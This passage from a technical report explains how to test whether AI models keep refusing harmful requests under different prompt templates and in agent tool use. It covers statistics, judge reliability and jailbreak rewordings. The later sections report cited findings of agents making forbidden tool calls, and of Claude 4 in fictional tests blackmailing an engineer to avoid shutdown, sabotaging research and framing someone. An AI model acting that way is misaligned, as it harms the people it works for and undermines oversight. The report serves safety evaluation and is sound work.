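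The p-value doesn't say how large the effect is. The increase and its approximate 95% interval are

(20 − 5) ÷ 500 ± 1.96 × √(25 − 15² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 3.0 ± 1.9 percentage points

or between 110 and 490 additional unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful requests.

A large p-value wouldn't prove that the formats are equally safe, since a small test can miss a real difference. It is better to decide the largest acceptable increase in advance and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If five requests had changed in each direction, the interval would run from about −1.2 to +1.2 points. That would rule out an increase of two points, but not one of half a point.

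Testing many formats makes it more likely that one will look worse by chance. A simple correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The example would pass with six comparisons (a threshold of 0.0083) but not with the 18 that *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) made between system prompts (a threshold of 0.0028).

The calculation also assumes 500 different requests. A hundred requests sent five times each provide less information, because answers to the same request tend to agree. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every case three times and found 16 significant differences. When they kept only one run of each case, 13 remained significant.

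### When no request gets an unsafe answer

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of unsafe answers is q, the chance of seeing none in 300 requests is

(1 − q)^300

With q at 1%, this is 0.049, so about one test in 20 would find nothing wrong with a model that fails once in every 100 harmful requests. The highest rate that remains compatible with zero failures, at 95% confidence, is

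1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If a model is tested on n requests in its deployment format and none produces a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

Even then, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. The Gemma student that Budathoki and colleagues distilled with the chat template gave harmful answers to 51.4% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, but only 4.0% of those in AdvBench. Different judges scored the two sets, which may explain part of the gap. An operator should test several kinds of harmful request and report the results for each separately.

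### Scoring the answers

The choice of judge can change a format's apparent effect more than the format itself does, as the two scores from Jiang and colleagues show.

| Model and input | Harmful by phrase search | Harmful by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, own template | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Vicuna, no control tokens | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-2 with a jailbreak that disguises words, own template | 73.1% | 5.8% |
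| Llama-2 with the same jailbreak, no control tokens | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-3.5, answer begun with an opening tailored to the request | 30.2% | 58.1% |

On Vicuna, removing the control tokens appears to raise the share of harmful answers by 85 points when measured by the phrase search, but by only 37 when measured by the judge. For Llama-2 under the jailbreak, the phrase search understates the effect, at 27 points compared with the judge's 88. It had already counted most answers as harmful under the correct template, which left little room for an increase. For GPT-3.5, the phrase search counted fewer answers as harmful than the judge did, probably because some answers included a refusal phrase and then helped anyway.

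Phrase searches can work well for detecting refusals in fluent answers. Cartagena and Teixeira's search gave the same result as a GPT-5.2 judge 97.1% of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements, the search had missed a refusal. The nonsense that a faulty template can produce is still a problem for phrase searches.

Judge models make mistakes too, and these matter more when unsafe answers are rare. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to classify refusals, and Opus 5's labels matched those of Claude Fable 5 on 97.4% of 538 examples. That is good agreement, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. If a judge mislabelled 2.6% of answers, the rate at which these two models disagreed, it would make 13 errors per format in a test of 500 requests, almost as many as the difference of 15 in the worked example.

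A person can check the important cases quickly. In the example, only 30 requests got an unsafe answer in at least one format, so there are 60 answers to read. The person checking should also read a random sample of the other 470 pairs, in case the judge missed something, and shouldn't know which format produced which answer. It is also useful to check for repetitive or meaningless text. Gupta and colleagues screened some of their outputs for this before judging them, and did not interpret any rate when a quarter or more of the outputs were of this kind.

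### Refusals under small rewordings

A refusal may also depend on the exact wording of the request. In January 2026, Heverin (*Prompt Injection Evaluations*) took about 65 requests for harmful material that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused and reworded each one 25 times, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. Heverin then sorted the answers by hand into refusals, partial help and full help.

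| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Original requests with at least one failure in 25 | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Failures on requests for ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Failures on requests for malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The failures were concentrated on certain requests. If every rewording had the same 5.3% chance of getting past GPT-4.1, about 74% of the requests would have had at least one failure in 25 tries. Only 32% did, and those requests averaged about four failures each. The type of material requested predicted failures better than the type of rewording.

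These figures probably overstate how fragile the refusals were. Some rewordings asked only for a general description, which a model could reasonably give. The study also has no repeated runs of the original wording, so some failures may be due to chance. Both models are old. Still, the pattern is a good reason to include several wordings of each request in a format test, since a single wording could make a borderline request look safe in both formats.

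With several wordings, the operator should first calculate one difference for each request:

d = share of unsafe answers in deployed format − share of unsafe answers in training format

Software can then flip the sign of each d at random, thousands of times, and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This counts each request once, however many wordings of it were tested. Larger evaluations can use a statistical model that estimates how much requests differ in difficulty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) demonstrated this approach on results from 22 language models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

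### Why chat tests can miss what an agent does

A model with tools can do harm while its text looks safe. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for fields such as medicine, finance and law. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as opening patient records, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the final message.

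All six models sometimes refused in words after making a forbidden call. When the system message encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them. A reminder to check authorisation first helped every model, but 219 such cases remained. A judge that read only the final message would have counted all of these cases as safe.

The system message strongly affected the calls themselves. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral message, 73% with the safety reminder and 16% with the encouragement. For Claude, the figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. An agent test should therefore use the exact system message the operator will deploy.

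Much of Claude's lead came from not using tools at all. It made no calls in 74% of neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models were similarly unsafe, with only 11% to 24% of those runs free of forbidden calls. As in chat, the test needs legitimate tasks to show whether a model scores as safe only because it does nothing. Cartagena and Teixeira included 3,887 legitimate runs, and their program wrongly flagged 3.8% of them overall but 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's.

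Operators should count attempted actions separately from completed ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked models to make bank transfers under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one 41% of the time when the software allowed them. A log of completed transfers would not include the blocked attempts, and the model might try the same transfers on a server without the block.

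The same Llama model never gave advice that broke the rule when it had no tools. With tools and the same prompts and rules, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of even the plainest tasks. The difference is large, but the comparison is between what a model says and what it does, and the evidence comes from one kind of task and two older models.

#### More than a change of format

Gupta and colleagues compared chat and tool use more broadly. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools. The last column shows how often a request the model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version.

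| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column counts only changes from safe to unsafe. The same calculation on the worked example would give 20 ÷ 490, or 4.1%, and ignore the five requests that became safe. The gap for Qwen3 is far too large for this omission to explain, but the smallest figures would be easier to interpret if the table also showed changes from unsafe to safe.

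None of these results measures formatting alone. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording along with the tools, because the tool versions name the tools to use. Even when the user's message stays the same, as in the bank-transfer tests, adding tools puts their definitions into the prompt and gives the model a new way to act. Three comparisons would help separate these effects.

| First condition | Second condition | What changes |
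|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | Same chat, with definitions of tools that the request doesn't need | Mainly the prompt's layout and length |
| Chat with unneeded tools | Same request, with tools that could carry it out | The ability to act |
| Agent task under the correct template | Same task and tools under a faulty template | The format alone |

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the chat-to-agent gap is more than a format mismatch. When the models had tools, activations in four of the five moved along the refusal direction, away from refusal. When Gupta and colleagues restored the activations' chat value along that direction, 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls disappeared, but only 13% to 34% of the other models' did. In most cases where an unsafe call disappeared, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. By contrast, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a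 similar correction to remove most of the first-token failures in two models when the prompt was the same and only the number of experts had changed. The comparison is rough, because Gupta and colleagues' refusal direction passed a standard quality check in only one of their five models.

### When safety training contains only chats

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own training, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools, which had worked well enough for models that people used mainly for chat. But when Claude 4 worked as an agent in fictional test scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

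Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some other part of training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the gap in safety training was the main cause. They first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. Average misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%.

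Another dataset worked better for its size, although it contained only chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these chats did about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader set of safety tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

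This is hard to explain as a format mismatch. If the model's good behaviour had depended on the chat layout, training on more chats should not have fixed its behaviour as an agent. The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their layout.

Layout and context did have some effect, however. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system messages to part of the chat training, while leaving the user's messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, yet the model improved faster on the agent tests. The improvement is described as substantial in the post's introduction but as small but significant in its results section. Because the system messages changed too, the tool definitions may explain only part of it. A developer whose safety data contains no tools could easily try adding tool definitions.

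In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Operators often give an assistant their own product's name, so their safety tests should use that name as well.

Training smaller models on written refusals has had mixed results. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that fine-tuned open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three cases, the models made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled the harmless requests. But Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using tools for harmless requests. Each case had a single training run. A developer who adds written refusals should therefore test both harmful and legitimate tool use before assuming that the refusals carry over to tool calls.

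### What official guidance asks for

Recent guidance supports testing under realistic conditions but says little about refusals in the deployed format. The closest is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote for outside evaluators. It says a test should reflect the conditions of actual use, including the prompt format, as far as practical. It also names chat template misconfiguration as one way a served model can get worse unnoticed, and asks evaluators to record the prompt template, model version and provider. Evaluators should check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

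The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal and agent tests, so some of its advice would need changing for a safety test. For example, it allows evaluators to adjust the formatting to suit the model. This is sensible when they want to find the model's best performance, but in a safety test it could remove the fault that users will encounter.

The guide recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a model that is being served incorrectly. The test set it suggests for this stage may have only two to five questions, which is too few to detect anything but a severe fault. A model can also match its published scores while its refusals weaken, as happened with several of the formatting faults described earlier.

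The guide draws on a NIST draft that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. It covers automated benchmarks of language models and agents, and says such tests can't meet every evaluation goal.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The requirement appears in an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter. For a format test, internal validity means that the format caused the measured difference, which the paired design addresses. External validity means that the result holds in real use, so at least one run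 must go through the deployed system. Reproducibility requires keeping the exact token lists, settings and answers. The chapter is aimed at developers of the most advanced models, so it probably doesn't cover many companies that serve someone else's open model.

Automated tests also can't cover everything people do with a product. NIST (2025) uses "field testing" to mean tests in which people use an application in a realistic setting. For a chat service, testers could paste long documents, return to old conversations and switch between devices while the server records the token lists. The operator could then use the paired test to find out whether the format caused any unsafe answer.
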